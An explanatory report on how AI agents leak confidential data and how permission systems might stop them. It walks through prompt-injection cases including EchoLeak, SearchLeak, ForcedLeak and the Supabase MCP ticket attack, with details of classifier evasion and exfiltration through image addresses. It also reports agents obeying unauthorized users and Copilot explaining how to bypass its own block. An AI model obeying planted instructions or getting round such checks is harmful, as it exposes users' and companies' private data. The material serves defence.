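*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models that screen job applications. When nothing in the input marked where requests came from, the models complied 65% of the time with an unauthorized user who asked them to drop a required qualification for one candidate. They were much more likely to obey the right person when requests were marked separately and the authorized ones carried a valid identifier. The paper didn't test whether models disclose secrets, but a model that can't tell who is allowed to change a hiring rule is unlikely to be better at judging who is allowed to see confidential information such as salaries.

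Agents can also be too hard to convince. In the live study, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be their owner and to have lost his accounts to an impostor. Both correctly refused. But they confirmed their decision by relying on a message from the owner's Discord account saying it was still him, which an impostor in control of that account could also have sent. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to convince them.

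### Sensitive information in ordinary requests

The requests help explain Jarvis's two answers about the Social Security number. The first request names something almost everyone recognizes as private. The second is for an email, which a mail assistant handles routinely, and the number is one detail in the text it copies. To withhold the number, the model would have to identify it during another task and then assess whether this reader should have it.

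In two cases, a model followed a rule against an action but revealed the information the rule existed to protect. In a transcript from Yang and colleagues' test, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to open a vault for an unauthorized user. When he offers a pretext, it gives him the secret session number from the vault while still insisting that he may not have access. Doug made a smaller slip when it refused to arrange a meeting between a stranger and its owner but revealed the owner's private email address.

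Agents may disclose information even when the document itself is marked confidential and they needn't judge from context. Of the 1,182 cases in *PrivacyPeek* (2026), 44 contain sensitive text with an explicit label that names who may see it and forbids disclosure. Only three of the ten agents disclosed less in the labelled cases. The other seven disclosed more, collected more sensitive information than they needed, or both, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the worst affected. This doesn't establish that labels make agents behave worse, because there were few labelled cases and they may have been harder in other ways. But a company that has labelled its files shouldn't assume that its agent will follow the labels unless software enforces them.

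### Helpfulness to whoever is speaking

The agent Ash published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them complained and rejected each remedy Ash offered. Ash agreed to remove the names from its memory, showed him the document and finally promised to leave the server. It refused to print its memory file but offered a record of what it had just deleted. After more than an hour, the owner wrote that the server belonged to Ash, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

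Shapira and colleagues conclude that their agents could not reliably represent whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) similarly attributes failures to models and software that emphasize "fulfilling the user request". It found that agents often treated requests to explore a network or list its files as routine troubleshooting, although an intruder would begin the same way.

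Yang and colleagues trace the problem to training. The usual format for training conversations has a single role called "user", no matter how many users there are or who they are. Developers then typically train the model to maximize a single score for the quality of its answer. Nothing in this procedure represents a second person who would be harmed by a helpful answer to the first.

Confusion between several users is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because GPT-5.2 leaked more in the paper's own experiment when it had only one person to deal with. GLM-5.3 protected the information from nearly everyone who shouldn't have it while serving nearly everyone who should, which suggests that developers can train models to do both when the prompt says who is authorized. But a company that can write a list of authorized people for the model could also give that list to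 ordinary software, which would apply it the same way in every round.

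## How can an outsider extract data through someone else's agent?

A list of authorized people is enough to stop Tom, because he asks the agent himself, but it does much less against someone who never talks to the agent. Suppose a stranger with no account at the company sends Ruth an email containing instructions for her agent, and Ruth asks the agent to summarise the morning's mail. If the model follows the stranger's instructions, the agent can open the payroll file with Ruth's token and send the contents out of the company. Any check of Ruth's permissions passes, because she made the request and may read the file.

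This is indirect prompt injection. The application joins Ruth's request and the stranger's email into one text, and the model cannot reliably determine which to follow. The stranger needs no password because the agent already has Ruth's access.

The most that an outsider could gain this way is

R(agent) − R(outsider)

An outsider with no access to the company's documents could gain everything the agent can read. If the agent uses delegated tokens, the outsider could get 200 documents when it answers Tom, even though Tom's own excess access is zero, and 900 when it answers the chief financial officer. Delegated tokens therefore limit how much an outsider can extract through one employee, but they don't prevent the extraction.

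### The three conditions

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three conditions that together let an outsider extract data: the agent reads text that an outsider could have written, it has access to private data, and it can send information somewhere the outsider can see. He had earlier coined the term "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, and he complains that developers now confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to say something embarrassing. Developers who make that mistake may conclude that the problem concerns only the model's maker.

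The third condition is easy to overlook because an agent can send information out without sending a message. When a browser displays an image, it requests the image from a server at a particular address. If the agent has written a secret into that address, the secret ends up in the server's log, where whoever runs the server can read it. A link works the same way once somebody clicks it.

Removing any one of the conditions stops this kind of leak, but each removal costs the agent something that people want it for.

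| Condition removed | Why the outsider gets nothing | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text | The outsider can't give the agent instructions | Summarise incoming email, read web pages, handle support tickets |
| Private data | The agent has no secrets to send | Answer questions from company records |
| A channel the outsider can see | The data stays inside the company | Write to customers, show images or links from other sites |

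Outside text is hard to remove because companies store so much of it in their own systems. A sales database, for example, contains whatever strangers typed into the website's contact form. Willison thinks the outgoing channel is generally the easiest of the three to close. Closing it would keep the stranger from learning anything, though planted text might still lead the agent to delete a file or give its user a false answer.

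The three conditions can come from separate products. An employee might connect her assistant to her mailbox and later to a web browser, without either supplier knowing about the other. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read public comments from anyone, open private code, and publish proposed changes.

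### A support ticket and a database agent

Supabase hosts databases, and developers can connect an agent to one through its MCP server. In mid-2025 researchers at General Analysis demonstrated how a stranger could read such a database by filing a support ticket. Willison (2025) quotes their account in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

Using only the access every customer has, the attacker submits a support ticket containing instructions meant for a developer's agent. The application stores the text in a table of support messages, as it does with any ticket.

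Some time later, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest tickets. The agent queries the database through an account called service_role, which has full access. The result includes the attacker's ticket, and the model treats the text in it as an instruction. It then queries another table, which stores tokens for connecting to other services. The developer asked only for a list of tickets, but their configuration gave the agent the access it needed for this second query.

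The agent then adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message. The attacker reads the tokens by opening the ticket on the website, where customers normally read replies. The tokens may also give the attacker access to the connected services.

Supabase objected to General Analysis's statement that service_role bypasses row-level security, the database feature that restricts which rows each account can see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that the rules remain fully enforced and that the MCP server was operating "at a higher privilege". The two statements are compatible because the database applied its rules correctly, but those rules don't restrict service_role. The customer's lack of permission therefore didn't prevent access.

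Willison and Supabase assess read-only mode, which stops the agent from changing the database, differently. Willison says it removes the outgoing channel, because the agent can no longer write the tokens into the ticket. Supabase says prompt injection remains "the number one concern" even in this mode, because the agent may still read out personal data. Both can be right. In read-only mode, the agent might display the tokens to the developer, who could have looked them up anyway, and the attacker would see nothing. But a coding agent often has other tools, and if one of them can contact a website, the attacker has another way to get the data. Willison still considers the risk of a read-only connection enormous.

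Supabase also recommends that developers approve every tool call by hand. Unlike in Tom's case, the person approving is the victim and has a reason to refuse. Supabase warns that people tire of approving calls and that some of a call's text may be off-screen. Its main advice is never to connect an agent to production data (real customers' live records). Developers can use a test database or anonymised records instead, which removes the second condition. That works for someone building an application, but not for a support team whose agent has to look up real orders.

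### Four flaws in office products

Researchers have found similar flaws in assistants that large companies use every day. Two of the cases below go by their CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.

| Case | Where the outsider's text came in | Authority used | Exit | Repair | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | The employee's own | An image address, through a Teams server | Microsoft patch, May 2025 | None; Microsoft reported no affected customers |
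| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | A public sales form | The agent's access to customer records | An image address on an expired trusted domain | Domain recovered, list of permitted addresses enforced, September 2025 | None established |
| CVE-2026-21520, Copilot Studio | A SharePoint form | The agent's connections | Reportedly an Outlook email | Microsoft patch, January 2026 | None, according to Microsoft's status |
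| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link the employee clicked | The employee's own | An image address, through Bing | Microsoft patch, by June 2026 | No public evidence at disclosure |

#### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, a research group now part of Cato Networks, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account.

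The attack began with an ordinary email from outside the company. Microsoft had a classifier, a program that tries to recognise planted instructions before they reach the model. The researchers got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the email's human recipient, without mentioning Copilot or AI.

Copilot had to retrieve the email for the attack to work, but the employee didn't have to open it. Assistants of this kind commonly search by meaning, using software that represents each passage as a point in space and retrieves the passages closest to the question. A short email occupies one point, so only a few questions would bring it up. The researchers sent a long email covering many common office subjects, and Copilot retrieved it when asked about various topics. The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the employee had to do nothing unusual, though she did have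 to use Copilot.

Once the email was in the model's context, its text led the model to write the most sensitive information in that context into an image address. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it missed some ways of writing them. As a second defence, the browser loaded images on Copilot's page only from an allowlist of sites. The list excluded the attacker's server but included a Microsoft Teams server that would fetch any address it was given. The browser therefore requested the image through Teams, which sent the information to the attacker's server as part of the address.

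Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to open files for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy again. The attack used two deputies. Copilot could read the employee's data, and the Teams server could reach the internet in a way that Copilot's page could not. The attack could expose only what was already in the model's context, such as the chat history and the files Copilot had retrieved for the question, so the attacker didn't have free use of the mailbox.

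#### SearchLeak

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that needed an employee to click once on a link to Microsoft's own site with a search query built into it. Copilot's enterprise search then treated the query as an instruction, searched her mailbox and put an email's subject line into an image address. Subject lines often contain one-time login codes.

Copilot protected against this by converting any image in an answer into harmless plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. This time the request went to Bing, which was on the allowlist and fetches images from other sites to analyse them.

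The demonstration extracted an email subject line. Varonis argues that the same method would have given an attacker anything the employee could open through Copilot, including salary files. This follows from the employee's permissions, although each request can carry only as much text as fits in a web address.

#### ForcedLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw

Noma Labs' *ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that outsiders could extract customer records from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, by planting text in a form where potential customers leave their details. According to SecurityWeek, the agent collected customer data and sent it out only after an employee asked it to process the entry. Salesforce's list of trusted sites included a domain that the company had let expire, so anyone could have registered it and received the data there.

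ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the report to 28 July 2025 and the repair to 8 September. Salesforce recovered the domain and began blocking agent output to addresses that aren't on its list. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), it said the list would keep its agents from calling or generating malicious links "through potential prompt injection". The repair assumes that some planted text will reach the model.

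Less is certain about the Copilot Studio flaw. Microsoft's official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), confirms that someone who hadn't logged in could view sensitive information, and classes the flaw as a form of command injection. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Microsoft's status for it as "Not Exploited". The description of how the attack worked comes from the security company Capsule Security, which calls the flaw ShareLeak. CSO reports Capsule's finding that agents treated text from a SharePoint form as trusted instructions, and the news site Claw Times (2026) says the data left in an Outlook email. The agent would then have been using the permissions of the accounts connected to it. If the agent's maker had connected her own account, a stranger filling in the form could have reached whatever the agent could read through that account.

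#### Has anyone used these attacks?

Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks, but no criminal use of them has been confirmed. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak affected no customers, and the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) found no exploitation outside research. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence of attacks when Varonis published its findings. As of September 2025, Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data through MCP.

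That is reassuring, but these attacks would be hard to notice. The employee's account reads the data, the browser contacts a permitted site, and in EchoLeak the planted text could stop Copilot from citing the email. Microsoft can see more than its customers can, because the data in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak left through Microsoft's servers. Its statement about EchoLeak therefore carries some weight, though Microsoft also has the most to lose.

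### Why a repair usually closes one exit

By June 2025, Willison had listed fourteen earlier cases of this type, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Almost all the vendors had fixed the problem promptly, usually by closing the channel the data left through.

Restricting which addresses a browser may contact is a good way to fix the problem because the rule is ordinary software, which engineers can test and get the same result every time. Removing either of the other two conditions would take away what customers pay for, since a mail assistant that can't read mail from outside the company, or can't search the user's files, has lost most of its purpose.

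But the agent still reads strangers' text and private data together, so the next route someone finds for sending data out may work just as well. The 2025 allowlist in Ravia's account of EchoLeak included Bing, and a year later Varonis used Bing to send data out in SearchLeak. Neither discoverer describes exactly what Microsoft changed, but Microsoft evidently still allowed images to load from Bing after the first fix.

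An allowlist also protects data only if every site on it is safe. Salesforce's list failed because nobody had renewed one of the domains on it, and Microsoft's failed because two of the company's own services would fetch any address on request. An allowlist can't prevent this unless someone also checks what each listed server will do when an outsider sends it a request.

Other products show the same pattern. In July 2025, Zenity Labs built a replica of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025) reports that an email to the agent was enough to make it email customer data back. Within months, a similar vulnerability called ShareLeak appeared in Copilot Studio, this time using a form instead of an email. Claw Times claims that Microsoft's patch for ShareLeak didn't fully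 prevent the data from leaving, but nothing in Microsoft's entry supports this, so the claim isn't established.

Capsule Security found a second flaw in Agentforce after Salesforce had introduced its list of permitted web addresses, which wouldn't have stopped data from leaving by email. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now has a person confirm email actions by default. That confirmation wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, where the data left in an image request that no one had to approve.

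In August 2026 Microsoft patched another one-click leak in Copilot. Varonis had found it by asking Copilot why it was blocking certain actions until Copilot explained how to get around the block. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) says the flaw affected both the personal and business versions, while the United Nations University describes it as a flaw in the personal version.

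The repairs still help. SearchLeak depended on three weaknesses, and Varonis says each was necessary, so fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. An attacker who has to find three flaws and get someone to click has more work than one who only has to send an email.

### Would a more resistant model solve the problem?

Suppliers also try to make the model ignore planted instructions. Supabase added warnings to its query results telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and checked that even weaker models, which are easier to fool, didn't fall for the attack. It also experimented with classifiers. Supabase says these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", without giving figures, and lists them among the things it got wrong.

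Supabase tested its defence against an attack it already knew about. A real attacker can change the wording once the defence is in place, as Aim Labs did when it addressed its email to the human reader. Ravia adds that good collections of real planted instructions are scarce, and that a classifier needs many examples because such instructions can be in any language or tone and on any subject.

These cases don't show how often the newest models follow planted instructions, because researchers publish the attacks that succeed. Neither Ravia nor Varonis reports how many attempts failed. Ahmed and colleagues' fake login pages, which fooled all seven models they tested, give a rough indication. Attackers who adapted to each model's defences might have done even better.

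Laboratories publish success rates for such attacks in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. A low rate means little unless the laboratory also reports how many attempts each attacker had, whether the attackers could adjust to the defence, and whether the test covered the model alone or the complete product.

Willison dismisses products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and elsewhere Willison calls even 99% a failing grade in security, since an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He is making an argument about adversaries, and these aren't measured rates. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a model ignores planted instructions 99% of the time, and a stranger's email reaches the agents of 500 employees. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one agent complies is

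1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

With a model that resists 99.9% of the time, it is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

So even if the model were ten times better, the attacker would still have a two in five chance. The outcomes wouldn't really be independent, though. That may help the attacker, who can subscribe to the same product, try different wordings on a private account, and send only the one that works.

Better resistance would still stop careless attackers and make attacks harder for the rest, which could be enough for an agent that reads only moderately private files. But the agent would have the same permissions and the same ways to send data out, so one successful attack would expose as much as before. Supabase suggests that companies that run the whole system themselves consider CaMeL, a design in which the model that reads outside text plays no part in deciding where data goes.

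Developers can train a model to obey its user and distrust the documents it retrieves, but in SearchLeak the attacker's words arrived as the user's own search. A model that followed its training perfectly could still have complied, because nothing in the text showed that the user hadn't typed it.

A model's resistance to planted text also would not affect what Tom can get by asking, since his question contains no hidden instructions to ignore.

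## How can each request be tied to the permissions of the person asking?

A company can stop Tom from learning the head of marketing's salary by having the personnel database refuse the query before the salary reaches the model. An ordinary access control list is enough, as long as the query carries Tom's identity and not only the assistant's. The difficulty is passing his identity to the database in a form that neither he nor the model can alter.

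### One salary query, from login to refusal

When Tom logs in to the assistant, the company's login system gives the application a token. This first token identifies Tom but is valid only for the assistant, so the database should reject it if the application passes it on.

When Tom asks about the salary, the application therefore exchanges the first token for a second. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define the procedure in the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693). *AI Identity* (2026) describes a version for agents, in which the application sends the login system Tom's token and a credential of its own. The login system checks both and issues a signed token in which the field "sub" identifies Tom and the field "act", short for actor, identifies the assistant. Nobody can change either field without invalidating the signature.

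*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) uses the same exchange for a gateway, a program that receives all of an agent's tool calls and forwards them to the right system. During the exchange, the login system has to check that the first token is for the assistant. The paper reports that the most common configuration mistake administrators make is to have it check for the gateway instead. Only the second token is for the gateway, so a genuine first token fails the check.

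Meanwhile the model has written a tool call with "head of marketing" as the argument. Software outside the model attaches the second token and sends the call. The database verifies the signature, takes Tom's name from the token and looks up his rights. Tom is allowed to read only his own salary, so the database rejects the request. The application adds the rejection to the model's input, and the model replies to Tom that it can't get the figure.

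Suppose Tom claims to be Ruth from payroll. The model may treat this as true and write the call again, but the software attaches the same token and the database rejects the call again. If the database returns "not permitted" for records that exist and "not found" for those that don't, though, Tom can still find out whether a file about planned redundancies exists.

The database log now contains both names. With a shared account, it would have omitted Tom, and with a copy of Tom's own token, it would have omitted the assistant. RFC 8693 also covers the second arrangement, called impersonation. *AI Identity* warns that companies that use unmodified OAuth for agents end up with either impersonation or broad fixed keys, and lose track of who did what.

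### Three limits on one request

Tom's rights alone would let the assistant open anything he can open, whatever he asked for. A stricter rule combines three limits:

effective permission = R(user) ∩ R(agent) ∩ R(task)

R(task) is the set of resources that the task needs, and the assistant may read a record only if the record is in all three sets. Zhou and Zhang similarly describe a grant for a task as a part of the user's authority that the organisation's policies limit further.

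Suppose Tom asks for a report on what the sales and marketing departments earned and cost last quarter.

| Record | Tom may read it | The assistant may read it | The report needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's sales | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Marketing salaries | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Notes in Tom's private folder | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Tom's own payslip | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

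The effective permission cannot exceed R(user), so the excess access is zero even if the assistant's own account can read every salary. The task limit reduces what outsiders can extract. If Tom may read 200 documents and his report needs 12, an attacker who plants an email can extract at most those 12.

R(task) is the hardest of the three sets to determine. The login system can look up what Tom and the assistant may do, but Tom's request doesn't list the records it needs. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent's plan is often incomplete when the agent receives its authority, because it discovers what it needs as it works. If the company sets the limit too tightly, it gets unfinished reports, but a loose limit leaves it relying on Tom's rights again.

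The limits in an OAuth token, called scopes, are usually too coarse to solve this: one might be "read personnel records". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds that scopes restrict what an application may do for a user without defining what the user may do. The database still needs its own rule about what Tom may read. Without that rule, having his name in the token doesn't protect any records.

### What MCP requires

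Authorization is optional in MCP, but a server that uses it must follow OAuth 2.1, an update to the OAuth standard. According to *Overlaying Governance*, the update makes the exchange of tokens more secure and improves how new applications register, but leaves delegation and scopes unchanged. Zhou and Zhang likewise find that MCP standardises how the two ends of a connection authenticate and what broad scopes they use, but leaves other systems to tie authority to individual operations.

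A personnel server can therefore follow MCP's rules and still query the database through a shared account, without passing on Tom's identity. Token exchange can pass his identity to the database, but the company has to set it up itself, with a login system that supports the exchange and a database that accepts the resulting token.

### When one agent calls another

If the assistant hands part of Tom's report to a research agent, the research agent can exchange the token again. The new token has one "act" field inside another, showing that the research agent acts for the assistant, which acts for Tom. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* claims that this gives the gateway a complete record of the delegation.

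That may be true inside one company, where the same login system issues every token. It is less dependable between companies. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but sets no common rules for preserving or validating the chain of actors. McGuinness (2026) finds in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that there is no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. Both documents propose a remedy, but they are still drafts.

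Each exchange also needs a login system to be reachable at that moment. *HDP* (2026) proposes a single record that travels with the task and grows at each step. Recipients could verify this record offline, and it would supplement the access tokens.

Even a perfect record of the chain doesn't limit what each agent can do, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains how authority can grow along the chain. Under token exchange, authority shrinks only if the agent requests a smaller scope, and an agent can request and receive a larger scope than the previous agent had. Tom gains no extra access from this if the database checks his own rights. But the agent is no longer limited to what the task needs, so a research agent that needed only sales figures could also open his payslip.

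### Agents with no user and databases with no user accounts

No user is logged in when a nightly payroll job runs, so there is no user token to exchange, and the company can apply only the limits for the agent and the task.

*AI Identity* describes a partial answer, a procedure called CIBA. The agent sends a request to the login system, which sends a prompt to the user's phone. If the user approves, the login system issues a token to the agent. This works well when an agent occasionally needs permission for something unusual while its user is away. It works less well for overnight jobs, which have to wait until the user wakes up, and a user who wakes to several prompts may approve them all just to dismiss them.

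Other scheduled agents do have users, but those users see the result only after the agent has read the data. If an agent writes a weekly summary for forty employees, the company has to decide in advance which records all forty may see and limit the agent to those.

Some older databases accept only one username and password for a whole application and can't read a token with Tom's name in it. The company can put the check in the tool that queries the database, as Quarkslab did when it repaired its medical application. This can protect the salary just as well, but a developer has to write Tom's and Ruth's rights into the tool or connect it to the company's directory. If other programs use the same database, each of them needs the same check.

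### A permitted tool and a permitted call

Developers also restrict agents by choosing their tools. An assistant with no personnel search can't look up a salary for any user, including Ruth, while one with a personnel search may be able to look up everybody's salary. If Ruth and Tom use the same assistant, the choice of tools can't give them different access.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined whether common software for building agents also checks each call. He audited two general frameworks for building agents, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. He read specific versions of the public code and traced what happens after the model writes a tool call.

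By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit don't check whether the values a model supplies are allowed. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. LlamaIndex checks that a tool with that name exists and passes the model's arguments to it. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer limit which actions are available and what the key can do, but within those limits it forwards the amount, the customer and other values the model supplied. A check of form rejects a number where a name belongs, but it accepts "head of marketing" because that is a valid search term.

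The makers of a general framework may not be able to know who is allowed to see which salary, but they could require the developer to supply a rule before a sensitive tool will run. Without that requirement, developers can still add a check themselves, but an application that lacks one works just as well in a demonstration. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the three, and he didn't examine the software that Stripe runs on its own servers.

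His own control, ScopeGate, is ordinary software between the model and the tools. It refuses calls to any tool the operator hasn't listed, then compares restricted arguments, such as an account number, with the permitted values. For payments, it checks that the amount is below a ceiling. Some actions also need a key from outside the model, which guards against the action running twice. If anything goes wrong during these checks, ScopeGate refuses the call. The operator writes the rules, and no model may write or change them.

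To test ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic used a fixed tool call that would change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default software carried out the call, and ScopeGate refused it. He then wrote 48 variations meant to slip past the rules, using look-alike letters, invisible characters and strange amounts. None got through the final version.

An earlier version of the payment check approved a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value in computing. Any test of whether this value is greater than another comes out false, so the check did not treat the amount as above the ceiling. A later version fixed this by requiring a finite amount within the allowed range.

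He also gave a model, GLM-5.2, 40 rounds to find a way past ScopeGate, and told it the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. ScopeGate refused nothing by mistake in ten harmless trials. These results are encouraging, but one person designed the control and wrote the attacks, and the payments were simulated. The 48 attacks were also hand-picked, so they can reveal mistakes like the one with the ceiling but can't establish how often a new attack would succeed.

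To show why such a check matters, the paper also reports how often 27 models attempted unauthorized actions after reading planted instructions that presented those actions as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind companies might choose for high-volume work, did so 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Both groups included models with high rates, and individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the difference between the groups, and the rates are for attempts in a test environment, not successful thefts.

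In separate runs, Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of cases when the planted instruction was crudely worded and in 45.9% when it was worded to look like part of the job. A test that used only crude instructions would have made the model look almost immune.

ScopeGate would need some changes to protect salaries. Mellafe Zuvic designed and tested it for actions with consequences, such as payments, so a company would have to put its search tools under the same control. His published procedure takes nothing from the session except the key that guards against repeated actions, so the operator would have to load different permitted values for Tom and Ruth. ScopeGate also doesn't restrict the text that the model returns to the user, so if a permitted call brings back a salary, the model can repeat it.

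### Four other ways to check a call

Other researchers have put different checks at the same point. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) checks which records a call would touch. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the tool and its arguments against rules for the current task. SEAgent, from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), checks the path of agents and tools that led to the call. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a grant no wider than the one it came from.

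| System | Measured protection | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AC4A | Two demonstrations, no success rates | Not measured |
| Progent | 1.0% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo (39.9% without it) and 3.9% on ASB (70.3% without it) | Reported as maintained |
| SEAgent | No successful attacks on AgentDojo or InjecAgent | 68.3% correct, against 73.0% without it, in the test with its memory on |
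| DelegateGuard | Leaks fell from 84% to 20% of attacked workflows | All 45 ordinary workflows completed |

AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent are sets of simulated tasks for testing agents against attacks such as planted instructions. Readers can't use the figures to rank the systems, because the tests used different models and attacks. DelegateGuard's figures come from a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B.

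#### Which of them would refuse Tom?

AC4A's check is the closest to the one at the database. An application arranges its records as a tree, such as year, month and day for a calendar. For each call, the software works out which records the call needs, subtracts those that the agent's permissions cover, and allows the call only if nothing remains:

needed − granted = ∅

In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read a calendar for June 2026 couldn't read July's events or add an event in June. A company could organize salary records in the same way and give Tom's assistant access only to his own salary. In the prototype, the user grants the permissions, which makes sense for protecting a person from his own agent. In the company, someone other than Tom would have to grant them. Sharma and Grossman suggest that supervisors or the legal department could do this.

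In Progent, a model reads the user's request and writes rules that permit only the tool calls the task needs. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that somebody sent by email, so the first rule permits only a search for that email. When the list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, the model proposes rules for those tools too.

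Before any change takes effect, a solver (a program that can compare sets of logical rules) checks whether the new rules permit more than the old ones. If they do, the change needs approval. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. Later in the example, one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if that instruction leads the model that writes the rules to propose allowing this, the solver flags the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

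This is a good defence against the stranger, but Tom's question is itself the task, so rules derived from "what does the head of marketing earn?" would presumably permit a search for the answer. Progent also supports permanent rules that apply to all tasks, and a company would have to use those to limit Tom's access.

SEAgent as tested has a similar gap. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond what the user's request requires, and their rules use attributes of tools, agents and databases but not of users. SEAgent does keep each user's history separate, so Tom couldn't get Ruth's earlier answers from the agent's memory.

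In a case study, SEAgent stops a confused deputy attack between agents. A search agent from an unverified source has no access to the front door lock, so it asks a trusted agent that does to unlock the door. SEAgent refuses the call because the path to the lock begins with an unverified agent. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this with only one case because they found no large test set for such attacks.

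DelegateGuard could refuse Tom if someone sets it up to do so. Its first grant lists who holds it, the purpose, the kinds of data, the permitted operations and the permitted destinations. Trusted software creates this grant from the user's authorization, and that software could consult Tom's rights first. Every later grant then has to stay within the earlier one:

G(child) ⊆ G(parent)

This narrows permissions, which a chain of tokens does not do. It also handles cancelled work, because cancelling one grant disables all the grants derived from it. If Tom withdraws his request, a research agent that resumes later can no longer send anything.

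#### Who writes the rules?

Each of these systems enforces whatever rules it has, including wrong ones. In AC4A, a developer has to write the function that determines which records a call touches. If a calendar's function lists only January for a call that reads until the middle of February, the agent sees two weeks of entries that nobody meant to allow. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these functions their system's most significant practical limitation.

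Tran-Truong and colleagues measured the effect of a bad rule by testing 45 attacks against the same enforcement software under two sets of permissions. None succeeded when the initial grant of permissions was minimal. When they added one external address to the permitted destinations, as somebody might do for convenience, 30 succeeded.

People also disagree about the right rule. In one test, SEAgent blocked two harmless tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted would solve this, as Ji and colleagues say, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so a stranger's text could then lead to those actions.

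When no rule matches a call, Progent and ScopeGate refuse it, while SEAgent allows it. AC4A shows an agent every part of a web page that nobody has assigned to a protected record. If a company adds a new payroll tool and forgets to write a rule for it, Progent and ScopeGate block calls to it until someone writes one, which is inconvenient but safe.

Letting a model write the rules saves work, but Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) object in *MetaPermit* that models may write different rules for nearly identical requests, and that rules written in advance can't cover everything people ask for. As a compromise, they have a model answer five fixed questions about each call, such as whether its arguments match the user's request, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. MetaPermit let no malicious call through in their tests. But they assume that the user's request is harmless, so MetaPermit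 has the same difficulty with Tom as Progent does.

Progent relies on human approval to correct the model's mistakes, which only 6% of rule changes needed on AgentDojo. Keeping prompts rare helps because people who see them all day stop reading them. But the 6% figure measures how often approval would be needed, not how well a tired employee would judge the requests. Shi and colleagues point out that legitimate and malicious requests for more access arrive through the same channel. An employee who has just approved access to Slack for her to-do list may not notice that the next request, for sending email, came from a stranger.

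AC4A has a setting, called YOLO mode, in which a model grants the missing permissions itself and the agent tries again. The paper says this mode isn't secure. Asking Tom to approve his own request would be almost as bad, so the request has to go to somebody responsible for the salaries.

#### Unfinished tasks and remaining leaks

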